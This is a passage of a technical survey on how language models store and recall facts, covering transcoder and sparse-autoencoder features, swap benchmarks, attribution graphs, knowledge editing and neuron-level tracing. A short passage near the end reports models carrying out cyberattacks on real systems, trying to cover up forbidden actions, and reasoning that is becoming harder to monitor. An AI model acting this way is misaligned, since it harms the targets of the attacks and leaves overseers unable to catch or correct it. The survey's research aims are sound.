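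The doubts are indirect, though, because Shabalin and Piotrowski did not report separate results for the phrase features on any of the three tests. They ran the seed and starting-point tests on layer 22, while the phrase features are in the first six layers. It would be useful to check whether the feature for "social security" returns in a second training run.

### Addition and the colour red

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero lowers the model's accuracy on sums from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski took a published transcoder with 131,000 features for that layer and selected the 87 that write most strongly in the same directions as these neurons. The decoders of 63 of these each closely matched one of the 28 neurons.

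Removing all 87 features lowered accuracy to 30.6%, almost as far as removing the neurons did. Removing only the 63 close matches lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Since removing the 24 lowered accuracy noticeably only when the close matches were also removed, they seem to contribute something that the close matches can replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, regard the 24 as products of incomplete training.

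In the other case, a transcoder gives a cleaner account than the neurons. Gemma 3 4B reads a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word "красное" and predicts "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word, and none of them stands for red alone. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder has two features whose strongest activations are all on the word "red". The decoder of one is approximately a weighted sum of four neurons' values:

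d ≈ 0.68 v₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 v₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 v₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 v₄₁₃₇

Neuron 5039 represents both "red" and "transparent", and neuron 7405 represents colours. Their sum has a similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The colour neuron helps to determine which of neuron 5039's meanings applies. A layer that combined neurons for "European capital" and "French" would presumably represent Paris in the same way.

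Such combinations may be common. When a feature in a similar transcoder was active, the neuron with the most similar weights was among the 128 most active neurons in 64% of cases, compared with about 1% for a random neuron. In 77% of cases, at least one of the next three most similar neurons was in that group. Many features seem to be related to a few neurons even if they copy none of them. This makes it less likely that the features are purely artifacts of the transcoder.

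The "red" example is still weak evidence, as Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge. It comes from one prompt, and on that prompt a different transcoder for the same layer used only neuron features, including one that mixed "red" with "transparent" just as the neuron does. The example also comes closer than any of the other tests to involving a fact, since the model has to connect a Russian word with its English translation. But the two features are also active on the English word "red", so they seem to represent the colour rather than the connection between the two words.

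## Evidence from changing what the model recalls

The RAVEL benchmark replaces the values of some features at "Paris" with their values for Tokyo, then tests whether this changes one attribute the model recalls, such as the country, without changing the others. Huang and colleagues prefer such swaps to setting features to arbitrary values because most other interventions put the model into states that no real text produces.

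In most of these tests, SAE features separated facts no better than the raw numbers in the model's vectors. But nearly all of the SAEs were trained on the residual stream, so the results are only indirect evidence about feed-forward memory.

### Forty cities in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether four published SAEs separate a city's country from its continent. They kept the 40 cities with single-token names for which GPT-2 Small gave both correctly when the prompt included five examples. Pairing each city with all 40 gives 1,600 swaps for the country and 1,600 for the continent. They used 70% of the swaps for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

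Each swap changes the residual stream at the city's name. For every feature, training learns a number mᵢ that determines whether to swap it:

new value = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) × value for Paris + σ(mᵢ/T) × value for Tokyo

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and adjusting T during training pushes that value towards 0 or 1. The correct answers guide the choice of features, but the features themselves come from ordinary SAE training.

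Chaudhary and Geiger applied the same selection to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream vector. They call these coordinates neurons, but these are different from the neurons of a feed-forward layer. A third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions specifically for the test.

A vector of two numbers shows why swapping along directions can work better than swapping coordinates. Suppose the model stores the country along (1,1) and the continent along (1,−1). If Paris has the values 1 and 1, its vector is (2,0), and if Tokyo has the values 3 and 2, its vector is (5,1). Paris with Tokyo's country should be 3(1,1) + 1(1,−1) = (4,2). Swapping only the first coordinate gives (5,0), where both values are 2.5 and neither matches either city. DAS can learn the direction (1,1) and swap only the component along it.

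The score is the average accuracy on prompts about the country and prompts about the continent. The table also gives the share of city knowledge that remained when the researchers replaced the vector with its reconstruction and swapped nothing. Ranges cover the country and continent tests:

| Method | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Knowledge kept, layer 1 | Knowledge kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
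| DAS | 94–96% | 94–96% | 100% | 100% |
| Coordinates | 71–72% | 72–73% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 73% | 70% | 95% | 88–90% |
| Bloom SAE | 43–45% | 62–64% | 47–56% | 77–86% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve predictions | 52–54% | 39–44% | 35–67% | 61–83% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve later layers too | 57–59% | 40–44% | 0–1% | 76–84% |

Only the OpenAI SAE, which uses TopK, performed about as well as the coordinates. The near-total loss of knowledge in the last row is odd, because the same SAE got 82–86% of the country prompts right in the swap test, which presumably also used its reconstructions.

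Even a score of about 70% may reflect very little separation between country and continent. In layer 1, swapping the coordinates selected for country, 89% of the total, gave the right country 96% of the time but the right continent only 46% of the time. Swapping those selected for continent, only 12% of the total, gave the right country 97% of the time and the right continent 48% of the time. If nearly half of the city pairs share a continent, swapping every coordinate in the first case and none in the second would produce much the same result. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies follow the same pattern.

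The test also does not show what the feed-forward layers contribute. Layer 1 comes well before the middle layers where Meng and colleagues located recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. A direction for the country this early may represent what later layers use to look the country up, which would make it closer to part of a key than to a value.

### Larger models and newer SAEs

*MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a city's language as a third attribute. Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so a swap that changes nothing gets at least half of the answers right, and somewhat more when the two cities often share the attribute.

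Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, set these results beside swaps along randomly chosen directions. The table gives the percentage correct in each method's best layer:

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
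| SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Random directions | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |

SAE features beat random directions by ten points on continents, but by at most six on countries and four on languages. Averaged over all layers, they score within three points of random directions on every attribute. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than coordinates, and they find the same in most of their other tasks, such as locating the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

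Results on the version of RAVEL by Karvonen and colleagues look better. A published SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.706 in Chanin's tests, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for newly trained ones, compared with 0.5 for changing nothing. Swaps using the new SAEs changed the chosen attribute in about 70% of cases and left the others unchanged in about 74%, so the features clearly affect what the model recalls, but not always just the intended attribute. The score is also a poor measure of what SAE training adds, since Korznikov and colleagues got an equally good result from an SAE whose decoder directions had to stay near random starting points.

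### Is it fair to compare SAEs with trained directions?

One defence of SAEs is that nobody trained their features for this test. An SAE has to describe everything in a vector, while DAS needs to find only one attribute and learns from the correct answers. Mueller and colleagues say it is unsurprising that DAS does best, and they treat its score as an upper reference point.

This is a good reason not to treat the gap between SAEs and DAS as a failure of SAEs. The DAS scores may also exaggerate how neatly a model separates its knowledge. Chaudhary and Geiger used different swaps for training and testing, but the same cities appear in both. With only 40 cities and 768 dimensions, a method that chooses its directions freely may find some that work for these cities without reflecting how the model organises its knowledge in general. Muratore and Mathis also cite earlier work in which a swap changed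 the output through a pathway unrelated to the concept that the swapped directions were supposed to represent.

Nobody trained the coordinates for the test either, so the defence does not explain why SAE features fail to beat them. The same supervised procedure selected both and could include as many features as necessary, so splitting "in France" into several features would not by itself lower an SAE's score.

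SAEs are at a disadvantage in this comparison because their reconstructions lose information, while coordinates lose none. This could explain much of the Bloom SAE's low score, but it can hardly explain the OpenAI SAE's result in layer 1, where it kept 95% of the city knowledge. There are also many more SAE features than coordinates to select from, which makes it easier to overfit the training swaps. Even allowing for both problems, the results count against the claim that these SAEs separate facts better than the vectors they were trained on. They do not rule out good features for whole cities, because a single feature for Paris could encode both its country and its continent.

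### Interventions on transcoder features

Only Ye and colleagues seem to have published this swap test for a transcoder. Swapping features in a single layer changed the chosen attribute in just 1% of cases. Nobody seems to have swapped transcoder features in several layers at once, which would be a fairer test if recall builds up across layers.

Other experiments switch transcoder features off or amplify them. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that control the language of a translated word. For some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active features left the answer unchanged, and the method's final accuracy was 27%. The researchers suspect that part of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error. If so, a model could still recall a fact after researchers remove every feature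 that seems to represent it.

In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) studied questions whose answers depend on the year. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features in the early layers that are active whatever year the question names, such as one for four-digit years. They replaced each feature's activation *z* with −2(z + 1), which reverses the feature instead of just switching it off. For questions about 2020, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the expected answer, fell from 0.91 to 0.38. Treating 31 arbitrary features the same way lowered it only to 0.74.

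The result was worse than the 0.51 for questions with relative wording such as "most recently", so the model did not simply ignore the year. The model also gave more answers that fit neither wording. The intervention had no effect on unrelated arithmetic and common-sense questions in Gemma or Llama 3.2 1B, but it had a large effect in Qwen3 4B. Amplifying about 40 features for a single year was less effective. For 2020, it raised the F1 score on questions that did not name the year from 0.07 to 0.18, while naming the year gave 0.35. Features for years help select among many facts, so these experiments do not isolate the memory of any one fact.

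In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) start from individual facts. They use MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several layers, to make Gemma 2 2B output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then look for cross-layer transcoder features whose role changes after the edit, and adjust those features in the unedited model.

Adjusting a single feature rarely changed the answer much. Across 24 edits, adjusting the top 5% of the features the researchers had flagged raised the new object's logit (its score before the softmax) by about 10. Adjusting the same number of features, chosen by their influence on the answer, raised it by about 6. Ranking by influence worked about as well for suppressing the old object, and better once the researchers had filtered out features that also changed on unrelated facts. Some of the flagged features were for the history and geography of the places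 involved, which suggests a broad set of associations rather than a feature for the Eiffel Tower's location.

### Editing and removing knowledge

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use transcoder features to edit facts permanently. They trace which features contribute to the old answer and keep those that are active on the last token of the subject. An optimisation then changes these features' decoder directions until the model gives the new answer. The difference goes into the residual stream:

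change = Σᵢ zᵢ (d′ᵢ − dᵢ)

Here dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the old and new decoder directions. In key-value terms, the method keeps the keys and rewrites the values. After 1,000 successive edits from CounterFact, the dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME, the results were:

| Model | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrase | Other subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
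| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

MEMIT scored at most 10% on each of these measures after the same number of edits. SCAN also left performance on six general benchmarks largely intact after 3,000 edits.

These are good results for an editing method, but much of the precision may come from a separate step, in which SCAN stores the features it edited for each fact and applies an edit only if a new prompt activates a sufficiently similar set. SCAN therefore works partly like an index of subjects. The CounterFact check for side effects uses prompts about other subjects, so it does not test whether changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome affects what the model recalls about its height.

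Some of the traced features are also general. Liu and colleagues traced the fact that Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's mother tongue was Dutch and found two features that promote the names of many languages. The same features were active for another native speaker of Dutch. Features active on the subject's last token were much more specific. In Qwen3 8B, the average overlap between the feature sets for two wordings of the same fact was 0.59, compared with 0.16 for different subjects. Features that identify a person would be expected to show this pattern whether or not they store the person's native language.

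Removing knowledge without side effects has been harder. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove potentially dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. Changing a single biology-related feature was enough to remove the knowledge needed for some of the test questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to give them negative values. Changing many features at once removed knowledge of several topics, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing method that retrains the model.

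If a feature were the model's only route to the knowledge, setting it to zero should have been enough to prevent recall. A negative value removes the feature's contribution and also pushes the model in the opposite direction, so the model may avoid a topic it could still recall by another route. In later work, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamps features only under certain conditions, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) trains SAEs contrastively.

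### A changed answer does not locate the fact

An edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the original fact. Suppose layer 10 raises the score of "France" by 3 whenever the prompt is about Paris. An editor changes layer 15 so that it raises the score of "Italy" by 5. The model now answers "Italy", although layer 10 still stores the old fact and still adds 3 to the score of "France".

This fits the finding in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) that the noise experiment does not show which layer is best to edit. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of editing, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. In one variant, the noise experiment did help predict how well an edit worked, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

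The same caution applies to features. SCAN's optimisation can write a new answer into any decoder direction that is active at the right time and has enough influence on the output. Its success shows that the feature's key activates at a suitable moment to intervene, but does not show that the feature's original value contained the old answer. A swap is somewhat better evidence because it uses values the model produces for another city. But a successful swap in the residual stream shows only that the information passes through that point.

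The evidence is also ambiguous when removing a feature doesn't stop the model from recalling a fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes earlier findings that later layers partly compensate when a researcher switches off a layer, and that edited models can return to the old fact under adversarial prompts. A transcoder feature could therefore represent a real contribution to recalling a fact even if the model still answers correctly without it.

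## Tracing a single fact through transcoder features

Switching a feature off can show that it influences an answer, but not which steps lead to that answer. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps by diagramming the features active on one prompt, with arrows for how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The paper's graphs can show how the model combines two facts, but much less of how it looks up either one.

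### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues replaced all of Haiku's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. This replacement model does not always give the same answer as Haiku, so they adjusted it to each prompt. They copied the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from every other token, from Haiku's own run on the prompt. They also measured the difference between each feed-forward layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and added it back as an error node. The adjusted model reproduces Haiku's output, but only on that prompt.

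With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to every feature is a plain sum of what earlier parts of the model have written. If feature *i* in layer *m* and feature *j* in a later layer *n* are active at the same token, the arrow from *i* to *j* has the strength:

zᵢ × [dᵢ(m→m) + dᵢ(m→m+1) + … + dᵢ(m→n−1)] · eⱼ

This is the earlier formula for ordinary transcoders, except that a cross-layer feature has written to several layers by the time feature *j* reads the residual stream. Hanna and Ameisen note that these direct effects are exact as long as attention and normalisation stay fixed.

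Suppose a feature that makes "Austin" more likely has an activation of 10, ignoring its bias. Features for Texas might contribute 4, features for capital cities 3, features for Dallas 1 and error nodes 2. A fifth of the activation then comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Each error node is a fixed correction with no incoming arrows, so researchers can't trace that part further back.

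The full graph is too large to read, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. Researchers then read the texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features with related meanings by hand. Lindsey and colleagues write that a practised reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has an overall picture within one or two hours. The grouping hides some differences between features. In the graph for a question about Dallas, for example, one of the features labelled "Texas" is active on text about law and government in Texas, although the question is not about those topics.

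Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers test it by intervening on the original model. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation, then check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before seeing the results.

Some of the agreement is automatic, however. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers apply the change up to a chosen layer and hold the activations before it at their changed values. Direct effects before that layer then have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

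### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

The graph has groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for the word "capital", as well as a group that promotes the names of capitals in general and one that promotes "Austin". The Dallas features activate the Texas features, the "capital" features activate the group that promotes capitals, and both routes lead to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also find a shortcut alongside this two-step route. One feature in a late layer is active just before "Austin" but makes that word less likely. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

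Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the group that promotes capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals led the model to give an answer that was not a capital.

Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt activates features for California. When Lindsey and colleagues activated these features on the original prompt and inhibited the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated much more strongly.

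The swap is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Training rewards cross-layer transcoders for leaving out intermediate steps, as in the hand-built Boolean network that Lange and colleagues studied. This makes the Texas step more credible, since it appeared anyway, and the shortcut less credible, since the transcoder could have produced one even if the model had none. Other researchers have traced the same task through neurons, which avoids this problem.

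### Where the lookup happens

The fact that Dallas is in Texas appears only as an arrow from one of these groups to another. In key-value terms, the arrow measures how well the value of the Dallas feature matches the key of the Texas feature, but it doesn't show which feature contains the association.

Two numbers are enough to illustrate this. Let the first stand for the city of Dallas and the second for the state of Texas, and let the Dallas feature have an activation of 1:

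| Where the association is | Dallas feature writes | Texas feature reads | Strength of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the value of the Dallas feature | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| In the key of the Texas feature | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |

If the association is in the value, an earlier layer has retrieved the state and the Texas feature responds to the result. If it is in the key, the Texas feature responds to Dallas directly, and would need to respond to Houston and every other Texan city in the same way. Inhibiting the Dallas feature weakens the Texas feature in both cases, so that experiment can't distinguish them. A cross-layer feature makes the location even less certain, because it can contribute to the outputs of layers far above the one it reads from.

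The second step is also ambiguous, because the later layers may have looked up Sacramento after the swap, or the California features may already have contained it, just as a feature for Paris can write the city's country, river and mayor at once. The graph shows that information about the state leads to the name of its capital, but not which weights store the pair.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that other work has studied single-step recall in more depth than their graphs allow. For a prompt about which country Paris is in, a graph might only have an arrow from Paris to France, which would be correct but wouldn't explain how the model retrieved the fact. Because the graph takes the attention weights as given, it also wouldn't explain why the information moved to the final token.

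In many, but not all, of the graphs by Lindsey and colleagues, earlier tokens have important features only in the early layers, while the final token has them in all layers. This suggests that attention often fetches information early and that much of the remaining computation happens at the final token. The pattern differs somewhat from GPT-2 XL, where the middle layers at the subject seemed to matter most, but the graphs come from a different model and method.

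### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how a model behaves when it has no fact to recall. When a user asks Haiku in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it found no record of such a person. It makes up an answer, pickleball, when it is given the same question as plain text to continue.

In the chatbot case, the graph contains "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that are active in any conversation with a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features, and both groups seem to be active by default. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal.

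The results of the interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them for Jordan sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names alone did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong compared with normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism.

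These features help control whether the model answers, but they don't contain the answer. Switching them on for Batkin had an effect even though the model had no stored fact about him to retrieve. In the Jordan graph, the answer "basketball" comes from two other routes. One depends on features for Jordan, and the other promotes sports in general because the question contains the word "sport". Only the Jordan route depends on knowing who the person is, so counting all the features that promote "basketball" would mix the two.

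A model can also recognise a name without having stored the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. Recognising the name had apparently led the model to answer. A feature for a familiar person is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored any particular fact about that person.

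In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already used SAEs to find directions for known and unknown entities. The SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet the directions also influenced whether the chat version refused to answer. The researchers suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that these directions disrupt the attention of heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the final token, so recognition may affect whether a stored fact reaches the answer. An attribution graph would miss this effect because it copies the attention weights from the original run. Both studies report that models represent whether a name is familiar, but they describe different ways this could affect recall.

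### How many prompts give a useful graph

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does on those prompts. The Dallas graph therefore shows that a two-step route can exist and that the method can find it, but not how often the model recalls facts this way.

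A missing feature is also hard to interpret. Researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined, but they could not tell whether the model had not planned a rhyme in the rest or the transcoder lacked features for it. Similarly, if no feature for an obscure town's country appeared in the graph, the information could be in an error node, or the transcoder could be representing it through more general features.

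Many of the features that do appear may be copies of single neurons rather than new units of memory, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in transcoders for open models.

### Graphs for open models

Outside researchers cannot check the Haiku results directly, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they can apply the method to open models. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented it, including participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, who released a library called Circuit Tracer. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, with a separate transcoder for each layer, and later added Qwen3 4B. Neuronpedia's blog describes a later version that also works with cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method in a more controlled setting, where researchers already had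 an account of the mechanism to compare with the results.

Hanna and Ameisen made what they call the largest study of such graphs on open models, covering five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They studied planning rather than factual recall, but their checks would be useful for both. In one task, the models had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", which requires working out the number before writing it. In a related task, they amplified the features for a planned word such as "accountant" to five times their normal activation. This made the matching article "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed, whereas amplifying random features did not improve performance.

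Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the intervention while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planned-word features seem to work largely through other features. The same test on the Paris example could show whether a feature promotes "France" directly or activates other features that do. They also note that a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is". That would fit the view that the model recalls a fact at the subject, before it has to give the answer.

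The Haiku results on rhyming couplets did not carry over to Qwen3, where even the larger models rarely planned far ahead. This may be a real difference between the models rather than a failure of the method.

### Memorised text

In a reply to a reader of their study, Lange and colleagues mentioned that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences and said they could not yet explain why. The failure is surprising because a memorised passage should be the easiest case for a key-value reading. The beginning acts as a key, the next word as a value, and no reasoning is needed.

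They did not give a failure rate or say whether "fail" means large reconstruction errors, wrong predictions or misleading graphs. The closest published evidence is their study of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the graph has two important groups of late features. One promotes forms of "sell", while the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. When the researchers tested the verb features on generated prompts, the features were active at the expected place in 11 of the 20 prompts with such lists and in none of the 20 without. A moderate reversal of these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The model therefore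 seems to use a general rule about verbs even in a passage it has memorised.

In the cross-layer transcoder, the researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. Its features for "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers, and those features represented individual tokens or were active almost everywhere. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model looks up the word from the preceding tokens, without using general knowledge of grammar.

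Lange and colleagues also compared the two kinds of transcoder on 60 prompts, a third of them memorised, although the published curves cover only 45. The contribution to the answer grew steadily with depth in the ordinary transcoders, whereas nearly all of it came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder. Lange and colleagues did not show results for the memorised prompts separately, so the comparison shows a general reliance on early layers, not a problem specific to memorised text.

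One possible explanation is that the transcoder saw far fewer copies of such passages in training than the language model did. Another is that it replaces several steps with a shortcut that works on common text but fails when the exact wording matters. Neither has direct support yet. Lange and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's decoder separately to discourage shortcuts, but a researcher who tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

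A direct arrow in a graph does not prove that the model stored the answer. A graph that connects "Paris" straight to "France" could reflect a real lookup, or it could omit a general step about French cities. Comparing it with a graph from ordinary transcoders would help distinguish the two.

### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to describe models completely in this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the team had mainly focused on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

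Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Developers now need to explain incidents such as cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. They also worry that a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch such behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

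Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well, and where it can test its solutions empirically.

These decisions are about where research effort is most useful, so they are not evidence that transcoders fail to recover facts. But in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had already expected that cross-layer transcoders would not be the best long-term way to describe a model, or would at least be very incomplete. Finding where a model stores the country of a small town requires a full account of its memory, while finding out which incident-related thoughts it had may not. Work on locating stored facts may now depend more on researchers outside these two teams, such as Zhuo and colleagues, who released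 their cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base a month before Lindsey's announcement.

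## Tracing a single fact through neurons

Neurons are part of the model itself, so tracing a fact through them involves no reconstruction error and no doubt about whether the units exist. The results also limit what a transcoder can recover, because if no neuron is dedicated to a fact, a transcoder feature for that fact is at best a summary of several neurons. Most researchers who have traced facts this way find that many neurons contribute to each one, but they disagree about whether a person can interpret what those neurons do.

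### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for neurons that seem to express a particular fact. They looked for neurons that matter across different wordings of the same fact. Changing these neurons can affect the model's answer.

However, all wordings of a fact share its subject and object, so a neuron for Paris or France could pass this test without storing the link between them. When Meng and colleagues compared the method with ROME, editing the selected neurons barely changed the model's answers. Either the selected neurons did not hold the facts, or each held too little of a fact to change the answer.

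### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fully explain how a model looks up one kind of fact. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model, the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and had it name each athlete's sport. Athletes are a useful test because a first name or surname alone rarely determines the sport. The model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but it should not give that answer for someone called Michael Duncan just because he shares a name with each of them.

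The researchers simplified the model step by step and checked how often it still gave the right sport. They had selected athletes for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the correct answer, so the original accuracy is 100% by design:

| Simplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 100% |
| Read the sport directly from the name's last token, using the weights of one attention head | 98% |
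| Also drop the text before the name, and attention from layer 2 on | Up to 94% |
| Also stop after layer 6 | 85% |
| For names of two tokens, also replace the first two layers with a sum of two vectors, one per token | 86% |

The figure does not fall in the last row because that row covers a different set of athletes. The remaining part is a stack of five feed-forward layers, layers 2 to 6, counting from 0. It receives the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and returns a vector from which a linear function can extract the sport. These layers are in about the first fifth of the model, earlier than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified in GPT-2 XL.

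The Google DeepMind team also found that the model could look up the sport from the name alone with little loss of accuracy. This supports the view that a model retrieves properties of a subject before the prompt specifies which one is needed.

### Two explanations that failed

The simplest explanation of the five layers is that single neurons detect whole names. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, a neuron with the activation ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is active only when both words appear. A set of such independent neurons could then write every fact the model stores about each athlete.

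Two experiments count against this account, under which the five layers should not depend on one another and the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. In one, the researchers replaced what one layer passes to another with its average, and the model's predictions became significantly worse, especially when the information came from layer 2. In the other, they set each neuron in the five layers to its average in turn and measured the effect on nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between two facts whose answers are years.

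Another test measured how much a neuron responds to the combination of two names beyond its response to each name separately:

excess = (both names) − (first name only) − (surname only) + (neither)

A neuron that adds up its responses to the two names has an excess of 0, and one that requires both names has 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Among the neurons that directly affect the sport, the median neuron produced only about 23% of its excess through its own nonlinearity, so earlier layers had already begun to combine the names. The Google DeepMind researchers consider this strong evidence against single-step recognition, but they warn against relying too much on such a complicated experiment.

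They then considered a two-stage explanation, which they call hash and lookup. Early layers would turn each name into a nearly unique vector, like a hash function that scrambles its input, and later layers would map these vectors to sports. The first stage is useful because a neuron that only adds up scores for words cannot distinguish the athletes' names from other combinations of the same words. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan contain the same four words as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so the two pairs have the same total score. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one of the other two names must too.

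The layers do break up this additive structure, with most layer outputs about 60–70% of the way to losing it completely. But a linear classifier's accuracy at recovering the sport rose fairly smoothly across the layers, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5, and known names produced longer output vectors than unknown combinations of first names and surnames. A pure hash would show neither pattern, because it would contain no information about sports and would treat famous and unknown names alike. A partial version of the two-stage explanation may still be right, but the team found it extremely hard to falsify.

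One neuron in layer 5 was easier to understand. It distinguished baseball players from the other athletes with an AUC of 0.893, and setting its activation to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified information about baseball that was already present, but it still had an AUC of 0.83 after the researchers removed the directions most closely linked to this amplification. It was also active on unrelated text, such as "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links". In key-value terms, the neuron's value is easy to read because it makes "baseball" more likely, but its key is much harder to read because it must respond to many players whose names have little in common.

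### Why a lookup table need not have readable steps

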